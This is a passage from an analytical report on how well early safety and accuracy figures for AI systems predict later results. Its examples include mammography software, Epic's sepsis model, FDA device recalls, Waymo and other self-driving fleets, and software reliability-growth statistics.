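MASAI tested a single version of one company's product. A different product might not do as well, since other medical AI, including a widely used sepsis model, has performed poorly in external validation. PRAIM offers some reassurance because it used another company's software and also found more cancers. That company, Vara, updated the AI models three times during the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

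In the Norwegian data, three commercial systems had almost the same overall accuracy at telling cancers from healthy mammograms. A newer version can still improve on one measure and not another. Version 2.1 of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%, so the update mainly improved results for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

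The other concern is that radiologists will come to rely on the software. In an experiment Sánchez describes, ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In another experiment, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Even the most experienced group rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

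Both experiments contained far more errors than radiologists would meet in practice, so they show that over-reliance is possible but don't measure how often it happens. The MASAI results include any cancers missed through over-reliance, and the AI group still had no more interval cancers than the other group.

MASAI cannot show what happens to a radiologist's own skill after years of using AI. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients could explain some of the decline. Sánchez suggests regularly testing clinicians without the software, since results with the software could stay good while unaided skill declined.

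## The Epic sepsis model and medical device recalls

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, but it performed poorly in external validation. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and patients are more likely to die when treatment is delayed.

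The model runs inside the patient record. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

### Epic's accuracy figure and the 2021 evaluation

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold.

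Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alert went off in 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

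With 2,552 sepsis cases in the sample, the sampling error on the AUC was about 0.01, too small for chance to explain the gap. The alert also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of those cases (7%).

Epic objected that the researchers had evaluated a hypothetical set-up, with a low threshold and without the tuning that hospitals should do first (reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more sepsis, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Hospitals could not retrain this version on their own patients, so they had little to tune except the threshold.

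One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

### Why the two figures differed

No single test establishes whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to define it from patient records. Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. Another group later tested the same model against diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of the range Epic reported.

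*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's revised model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The same scores for the same patients gave AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest is about half the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

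The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the patient then meets the criteria for sepsis. An evaluation can count this as a correct prediction even though the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,000 adults at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model was right 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time with only the scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Dutta and colleagues quote the strictest comparison, in which excluding scores from after treatment began lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

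In a study of nine hospitals, the model was less accurate where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In such hospitals, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal pulses and blood tests, so their scores overlap with those of patients with sepsis.

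Including many healthier people raises the measured AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. They were easy to rank below the sepsis cases, which raised the overall AUC.

The last cause is when researchers read the score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the revised model in 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. They first took one score per hospitalisation, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86.

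That method chooses the score using the time of onset, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. It also ignores false alarms for sepsis patients earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis usually stayed only a few hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%.

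These four causes overlap, so their effects do not simply add up. They also affect some kinds of prediction more than others. The same meta-analysis found that Epic's model for unplanned readmissions had an AUC of 0.70 in outside studies, compared with Epic's reported 0.73. The drop may be small because a readmission, unlike sepsis, has a clear definition and date.

### Later studies and the revised model

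Outside studies of the original model support the Michigan result, with a pooled AUC of 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) across 922,754 patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, trained on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions side by side at four health systems. The table lists one AUC per site or group of sites, calculated from one score per hospital visit where the study reported that.

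| Version | Where tested | Visits or patients | Definition of sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's three sites | – | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 38,455 | Clinical criteria | 0.63 |
| 1 | Pooled outside studies | 922,754 | Mixed | 0.65 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 227,091 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic's three sites | – | Sepsis-3 | 0.83–0.86 |
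| 2 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 227,091 | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Massachusetts, nine hospitals | 198,494 | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Boston area, three hospitals | 31,951 | Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |

The researchers' results supported Epic's figure for version 2. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four health systems, so easier patients or a different definition can't account for the improvement. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

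Staff at the four systems could see the alerts, which may have biased the results. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how Sepsis-3 identifies a case, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. In Massachusetts the model ran silently and still had an AUC of 0.89, which suggests this bias was small. But Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUC dropped to 0.75 on scores from before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

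A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at the four systems had sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because version 2 is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert caught about 42% of all cases there.

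In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

### TREWS and sepsis deaths

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital also needs to know whether the alert saves lives. The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University with advice from nurses and intensive care doctors.

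*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 590,736 patients whom TREWS monitored at five hospitals. The main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom a TREWS alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval, 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no clinician did. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, equivalent to a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%.

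TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the study measured the benefit of responding quickly to an alert and had no group without one. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is well staffed or when they already suspect sepsis, and those patients might have done better anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity and symptoms, but medical records don't capture everything that affects a clinician's response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but unlike the Swedish mammography trial, it didn't assign patients or hospitals at random.

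Studies of this kind can also make a weak model look effective. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after hospitals introduced an alert based on Epic's original model. They consider the result prone to bias because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert made staff look harder for sepsis, they would have diagnosed more mild cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if the alert saved nobody. The two studies of Epic's version 2, one at the four health systems and one in Massachusetts, did not measure its effect on deaths.

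### Adverse event reports

For medical AI more broadly, the main American record of problems is MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions and injuries, and doctors can report them voluntarily. The reports are public, but MAUDE has no data on how much each device is used, so nobody can calculate a rate from its counts. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, and many problems are never reported.

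Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi system, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports about it by then and has received at least 100 since, a roughly ninefold rise in the yearly number.

That increase is too large to be chance. Surgeons may have used the system more, lawsuits and publicity may have prompted more reports, or the new software may have made the system less safe. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. The increase is still a good reason to investigate.

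The database also misses problems that later lead to recalls. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of these, about half of all the recalled devices in the study.

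### Recalls

A recall in the United States can be a repair, a software update or a warning, as well as a removal from use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the FDA's recall records to 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), in which a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

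The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these numbers. Using data up to August 2024, Ren and colleagues found fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903 (4.8%), with a median of 15 months between authorisation and recall. The number of cleared AI devices has since grown to 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

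The 43% figure makes recalls look more concentrated in the first year than they are. It counts recalls rather than devices, and the average recalled device had three. Many of the devices were also new, so any later recalls had not happened yet. Lee and colleagues' survival analysis avoids both problems by following each device to its first recall and allowing for how long it had been on the market. In that analysis, 96.6% of devices were still free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. First recalls therefore affected 3.4% of devices in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

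The decline in these data doesn't necessarily mean that new devices are more dangerous to patients. A recall happens when someone finds a fault and acts on it. If the fault was there from the start, as in Cruise's software, patients faced the same risk every day until the recall, and an early recall meant that fewer of them were exposed. Manufacturers and hospitals may also check a device most carefully when it is new. The recall studies couldn't separate early danger from early detection because they lacked data on when each fault entered the software and how many patients the device had served.

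Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7). This is some evidence of early danger, since clinical testing can catch faults that are present at launch.

Ren and colleagues' raw data also show a higher recall rate for devices without a clinical study. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of these devices and 2.6% of those with a study. After adjustment, though, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped heavily. The adjusted figures may understate the difference, because they account for problems reported after launch, which are one way that poor testing would lead to a recall, and because the statistical method is designed to shrink uncertain effects towards zero.

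Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI, because a scanner with an AI feature counts as a recalled AI device even if the fault was in its wiring. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

A low recall rate for software is also weak evidence that it works well. Epic's original model ran as designed while missing two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, and researchers discovered this only by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Epic sold the model without FDA clearance, so it does not appear in either recall study.

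## How well the early figures predicted the later ones

The table below compares the main early figures with later ones. Most values are relative rates (the system's rate divided by the benchmark's), so 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes and 1.20 means 20% more cancers found. The early value is the first one published, even where a company later revised it.

Comparability is "close" if both figures count the same outcome in nearly the same way. It is "partial" if the outcome is the same but the counting, benchmark or study design changed, and "weak" if the outcome or the system itself changed. The Predator row gives raw losses per 100,000 hours. The Epic rows give AUCs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the ratio in those rows compares how far each AUC lies above 0.5.

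| Early figure | Early value (95% interval) | Later value | Later ÷ early, and lean of the early figure | Right direction? | Later value inside interval? | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google test cars, Michigan | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.0) | 0.32 | 0.14, pessimistic | No | No | Weak |
| Google test cars, Virginia Tech | 0.76 (0.2 to 1.9) | 0.32 | 0.42, pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.44) | 0.18 | 1.2, optimistic | Yes | Yes | Partial |
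| Waymo, police-reported crashes | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.74) | 0.32 | 0.7, pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Waymo, damage claims | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.75) | 0.12 | 0.5, pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Waymo, injury claims | 0 (0 to 0.71) | 0.08 | –, optimistic | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Waymo, airbag crashes | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.41) | 0.18 | 0.6, pessimistic | Yes | No | Close |
| Drones against crewed aircraft, 2003 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.02, pessimistic | Yes | – | Weak |
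| Predators lost, 2001–2005 | 14.2 (8 to 23) | 4 | 0.3, pessimistic | – | No | Weak |
| First-generation mammography software, cancers found | 1.20 (1.08 to 1.38) | 0.99 | 0.8, optimistic | No | No | Partial |
| MASAI interim analysis, cancers found | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | 1.29 | 1.1, pessimistic | Yes | Yes | Close |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | AUC 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.5, optimistic | Yes | – | Weak |
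| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | AUC 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 1.1, pessimistic | Yes | – | Close |
| Autopilot, deaths, 2016 | 0.71 (0.02 to 3.9) | None | – | – | – | – |
| Autosteer, airbag crashes, 2017 | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.79) | None | – | – | – | – |
| Full Self-Driving against average drivers, 2025 | 0.10 | None independent | – | – | – | – |
| Tesla robotaxis, "notable" incidents | 0 (0 to 1.9) | None | – | – | – | – |
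| Uber test cars, deaths | 29 (0.7 to 160) | None | – | – | – | – |
| Cruise, all collisions | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.69) | None | – | – | – | – |
| Zipline, serious injuries | 0, no matched benchmark | None | – | – | – | – |

The early figure gave the right direction in 10 of the 12 rows where direction can be judged. The intervals did worse, containing the later value in only six of the ten rows that have both. If chance were the only source of error, about nine or ten would be expected to contain it.

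Each of the four failed predictions has a more likely explanation than chance. The Michigan study counted light contacts that its human benchmark left out. Waymo's software probably improved after the first 71 million miles, and the Predator and its crews certainly did. The design of the first mammography study could only add cancers to the total.

A "yes" in that column can also be weak evidence that the early figure was a good predictor. Virginia Tech's interval was so wide that the later figure was likely to fall inside it. The MASAI interim result was also likely to match the later one because the two analyses share participants. Among only the women who enrolled afterwards, the ratio was about 1.6, slightly above the early interval.

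The ratios need care too. First-generation mammography software scores 0.8, which looks like a near miss, but the whole claimed benefit had disappeared.

### Which kinds of early figure held up

Early figures held up well when they measured large effects on fairly frequent outcomes, with known exposure and a matched benchmark. All five Waymo rows met these conditions and got the direction right. Excluding the row with a zero, for which no ratio can be calculated, the largest error was a factor of two. In the airbag row, the later figure fell outside the early interval, but only because the cars turned out safer than the early figure suggested.

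Even when the mileage was known, early crash rates could mislead if the human benchmark counted different kinds of collisions. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's collisions of any severity in San Francisco with two estimates for human drivers. Waymo had 57% more collisions than the estimate from police records corrected for underreporting, but 70% fewer than the estimate from ride-hail cars with recording equipment. They also describe a 2024 paper by Missy Cummings that concluded Waymo crashed four times as often as human drivers. That paper compared every contact Waymo must report with a human rate based on police reports. Dividing 16.5 contacts per million miles by a national police-reported rate of 4.1 repeats the mistake and gives a ratio of 4.0.

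First-generation mammography software is an exception that is harder to explain, because Freer and Ulissey had full exposure data and a matched benchmark. However, their study design was flawed, and the gain they claimed was modest. The MASAI trial's interim gain was no larger, but it held up in later results, and the trial had randomly assigned the women who took part.

NHTSA's estimate that Autosteer reduced the crash rate by 40% is the clearest failure among the before-and-after comparisons. There is no later figure to compare it with, but outsiders found that too much mileage was missing from the data to support it. The design can still give sound results. The 2007 mammography study was also a before-and-after comparison, but it had full exposure data, and a larger later study supported its main result.

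Developers' own validation has a mixed record. Outside testing did not confirm Epic's figures for its first sepsis model, but it did confirm those for the second. Waymo's staff wrote the early mileage studies, and IIHS later reached similar results. It helped that Waymo's crash reports were mandatory and public. Discounting all company data would have been wrong in about half of these cases.

Raw incident counts, such as drone sightings, could not be scored as predictions. Exposure data can be added afterwards, but only awkwardly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides 39 self-driving incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, with no significant trend over time (p = 0.27). The paper calls this comparable to the human rate of about 2.1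 police-reported crashes per million miles. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the database contains incidents that somebody chose to submit, and the mileage comes from companies' testing reports.

### Optimism and pessimism by field

The early figures erred in different directions. They were too pessimistic in five of the seven rows on Google's and Waymo's cars and in both drone rows. For medical AI, the two large errors were optimistic and the two small ones were slightly pessimistic.

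Tesla's driver assistance has no scored row, but outside corrections have mostly reduced its claimed safety advantage. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), early rollouts can favour easier roads, better weather and more attentive users, which is one reason to expect Tesla's figures to be optimistic. Tesla claimed a tenfold advantage in 2025 and a ninefold one in 2026, but if both figures used the same mismatched benchmark, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

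These results don't give a general accuracy rate for early safety figures. The table has only 13 rows with later values, and seven of them are about cars from one company. Several cases became well known because the early claim was strikingly right or wrong. The "ten out of twelve" result describes only these rows, and another author could have chosen different ones.

### Selective announcement

The early figures that reach the public are also a selection. Suppose ten fleets are equally safe, and each expects three injuries in its first stretch of driving. The Poisson formula gives the chance that at least one has a clean record:

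one particular fleet has no injuries: e^(−3) = 0.050

all ten have at least one injury: (1 − 0.050)^10 = 0.60

at least one fleet has none: 1 − 0.60 = 0.40

If ten equally safe fleets each average three injuries per stretch, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them can truthfully advertise zero injuries. The rule of three would give that fleet an upper limit of three injuries per stretch, which is its true rate. A reader who sees only the advertisement will probably guess a much lower rate.

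A single company can get the same effect by choosing among ten cities, ten months or ten kinds of injury. It can also choose when to publish. Clinical trials have this problem when researchers stop them early because the results look good. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* cites a review of 143 such trials, which had stopped after a median of 66 events and reported a median risk reduction of 47%. Trials with fewer events were far more likely to report large effects. MASAI's interim analysis avoided the timing problem because the researchers had fixed its timing in advance.

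Journals also select which results to publish. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* looked at 256 first studies in psychiatry, neurology and other fields that found a significant effect later confirmed by meta-analyses. Even among these, 59% overstated the size of the effect by more than 50%, and 38% by more than 100%.

Waymo did not need much luck to get its early counts of zero. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. At Waymo's later rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of that was 51%. Waymo (2023) then announced zero injury claims in 3.8 million miles, compared with 1.11 per million for human drivers. At Waymo's later claim rate, the chance of zero was about 74%.

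### Systems that stayed in use

Later data come only from systems that survived, which biases the comparison in two ways. Suppose a hundred fleets are each exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and each shuts down after its first severe crash. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 severe crashes per million miles, about 47 would be gone after 3 million miles each. The other 53 would have had no severe crashes, so their later figures would look disappointing by comparison. The fleets that shut down would have no later figures at all. Uber may have been an ordinary test fleet with terrible luck, but there is no later figure to check this against.

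The second bias makes early figures look too pessimistic. If worse systems tend to disappear, the ones that reach maturity are better than the early average. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo in San Francisco in 2023. A forecast for "robotaxis" that averaged the two companies would look too pessimistic today, partly because only Waymo is left to compare it with. Some of the pessimism in the table may come from this filtering, since the Waymo fleet and the Air Force's drones both stayed in service long enough to improve.

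A fleet that survives can also drop out of the comparison if its operator keeps its mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often a fleet crashes.

### Base rates from drugs and implants

Studies of drugs and medical devices have larger samples, and some cover every product approved in a given period. Most of the trials behind new American drugs enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.3%, and trials this short can't detect harms that take years to develop.

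Regulators keep finding new safety problems in drugs after approving them. Of the 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% had a significant safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The rate was higher for drugs with accelerated approval and for those approved close to the FDA's deadline.

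*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), with a median wait of 2.2 years. It counted ordinary new label warnings as safety actions, so the 69% isn't comparable with the 32%. A study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* estimated a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years.

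Outright removal is less common. *How safe are new drugs?* reports 22 withdrawals among the 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, or 4.2%. Survivorship bias should therefore distort the drug record less than the robotaxi record, where losing one company can remove half the evidence.

These percentages measure how often something new turned up, but not how far an early rate was off. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* (Golder, Loke and Bland, 2011) comes closer to measuring that error. It makes 58 comparisons of adverse effects between pooled results from randomised trials, which averaged about 2,200 participants, and results from observational studies, which were often far larger. On average the two agreed closely, with a ratio of 1.03 (95% interval, 0.93 to 1.15), and their intervals overlapped in 93% of comparisons.

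An average near 1 is encouraging, but it can hide errors in both directions. In one comparison, the trials found that menopausal hormone therapy increased breast cancer, while the observational studies found a decrease. The average also covers only harms that researchers already knew to look for, and the trials didn't always come before the observational studies.

Researchers have directly studied how estimates of a treatment's benefits vary with the order of publication. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared 82 trials of more than 10,000 people each with smaller trials of the same treatments. The results were similar overall, but smaller trials published before the mega-trials had more favourable results. The gap was larger for COVID-19 treatments. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found that odds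 ratios were 15% lower (more favourable) in small trials than in large ones, and 19% lower when the small trials came first.

The biggest discrepancies involve inventors testing their own implants. Labek, Frischhut and colleagues (2011), in *Outcome of the cementless Taperloc stem*, compared rates of repeat surgery for a hip implant, per 100 implants per year:

| Source | Repeat operations | Rate | Registry rate ÷ this rate (95% interval) |
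|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hospital | 4 | 0.06 | 9.5 (3.2 to 35.2) |
| Other published studies | 32 | 0.33 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| Australian national registry | 30 | 0.57 | – |

The ninefold gap could have explanations other than dishonesty. The developer's surgeons knew the implant well and may have had easier patients. The registry also followed patients for an average of 3.2 years, compared with about eight in the published studies, and the shorter follow-up would raise its yearly rate if repeat operations cluster soon after surgery. The estimate also rests on four events, so the true gap could be anywhere from threefold to 35-fold. For a partial knee replacement, *Outcome and reproducibility of data concerning the Oxford unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* found a registry rate 4.4 times that in the developers' publications.

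Hauer, Bernhardt and colleagues (2020) disagree, at least about partial knee replacements, in *Similar revision rates in clinical studies and arthroplasty registers*. Across 48 groups of patients from studies published between 2008 and 2018, the median was 1.00 repeat operations per 100 implants per year in studies with ties to the developer and 1.11 in independent studies. For the Oxford knee, the studies with ties to the developer had the higher rate.

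Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Hauer and colleagues left out older papers and included any study that had a developer among its authors or involved a company, while the earlier work on the Oxford knee covered the inventors' own results. Hauer and colleagues also treated differences of less than threefold as insignificant. By that standard, a developer's studies would count as having predicted a device's results even if the device needed repeat surgery twice as often in ordinary hospitals as in those studies.

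## Why a fleet's past rate may not hold as it grows and changes

A crash rate reflects the software, roads and fleet at the time the crashes happened. Anyone who uses it as a forecast assumes that these will stay much the same or that the changes won't matter. Waymo's injury rate has stayed fairly steady so far, but its recalls since 2025 show several ways that assumption can fail.

### New software versions

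Even without any updates, a clean record says less about the future than most people expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for t hours without failing, when nobody knew anything about its failure rate λ beforehand. The chance that it will run for another s hours is an average over all possible rates, weighted by how well each one fits the clean record:

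∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand.

Growth makes this worse because a larger fleet drives the same distance in less time. A fleet with 10 million clean miles that plans to drive 100 million next year has a 9% chance of a clean year (10 ÷ 110). Waymo had no injury claims in its first 3.8 million driverless miles, but had two by 25.3 million. The formula gives a 15% chance that it would still have had none by then.

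Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor with no prior knowledge of a system would have to see it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to give it an even chance of running another billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that how to represent ignorance is debatable, but say that the choice can't make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude. The assessor has to start with good reasons to believe that the system is safe.

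An update raises the further question of how much the old miles still count. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a severe crash on old software and 20 million on a new version. One can give each old mile a weight between 0 and 1, add the new miles and apply the rule of three:

| Weight of an old mile | Effective miles | Upper limit, severe crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
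| 1 | 220 million | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 120 million | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 40 million | 0.075 |
| 0 | 20 million | 0.15 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the software version the claim covers, which means giving miles from earlier versions a weight of 0. This seems too strict for a fleet whose injury rate has barely changed through many updates. But giving those miles a weight of 1 assumes that no update will ever make the cars less safe.

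Littlewood and Strigini wrote a formula for development methods that can also be applied to updates. After n successes in n attempts, and with no prior knowledge, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If 20 updates in a row have been safe, the next one still has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe, and the chance that the next 20 will all be safe is only 51%.

Waymo's school-bus recall began with an update of this kind. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known problems until the August 20, 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly determined that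 they were blocking the bus. Driving done before the release could not have revealed this fault.

The first known case occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, as Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The violations clearly continued after the fix, but their rate may still have dropped, since the corrected software had been on the road for about a year and the faulty release for only about two months.

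### Reliability growth

Updates usually improve software, and engineers try to predict by how much. They use reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers fix each fault, and then extend the curve. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units at the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time. At the 130th failure, after 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate had grown only 3.6-fold while total running time had grown nearly 12-fold.

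A fleet's failure rate may not keep falling as quickly as it did at first, because some faults cause trouble more often than others. Testers run into the frequent ones early and fix them. Each later fix removes a rarer fault and lowers the rate by less. Mishap rates for the Air Force's drones followed a similar pattern, falling steeply and then levelling out.

In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A single car would almost certainly never show a fault that rare, but a fleet of 4,488 cars running day and night would show it about once every 13 months. A growing fleet therefore keeps running into faults that were in the software from the start, even if its error rate per mile stays the same.

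The models also tend to assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can add a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. Some large systems stop getting more reliable after a long history of fixes, because another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applied these models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. It concluded that the models could help in planning tests if their predictions are continually checked and recalibrated. A later paper on the same problem, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues that extrapolating the disengagement trend is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

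### Using what engineers knew beforehand

Both papers prefer a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road miles with what engineers believed about the car before testing. In its simplest form it needs four inputs:

- p, the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out
- ε, a lower rate that the engineers think they have achieved
- θ, how confident they are of that
- n, the number of miles driven without a failure

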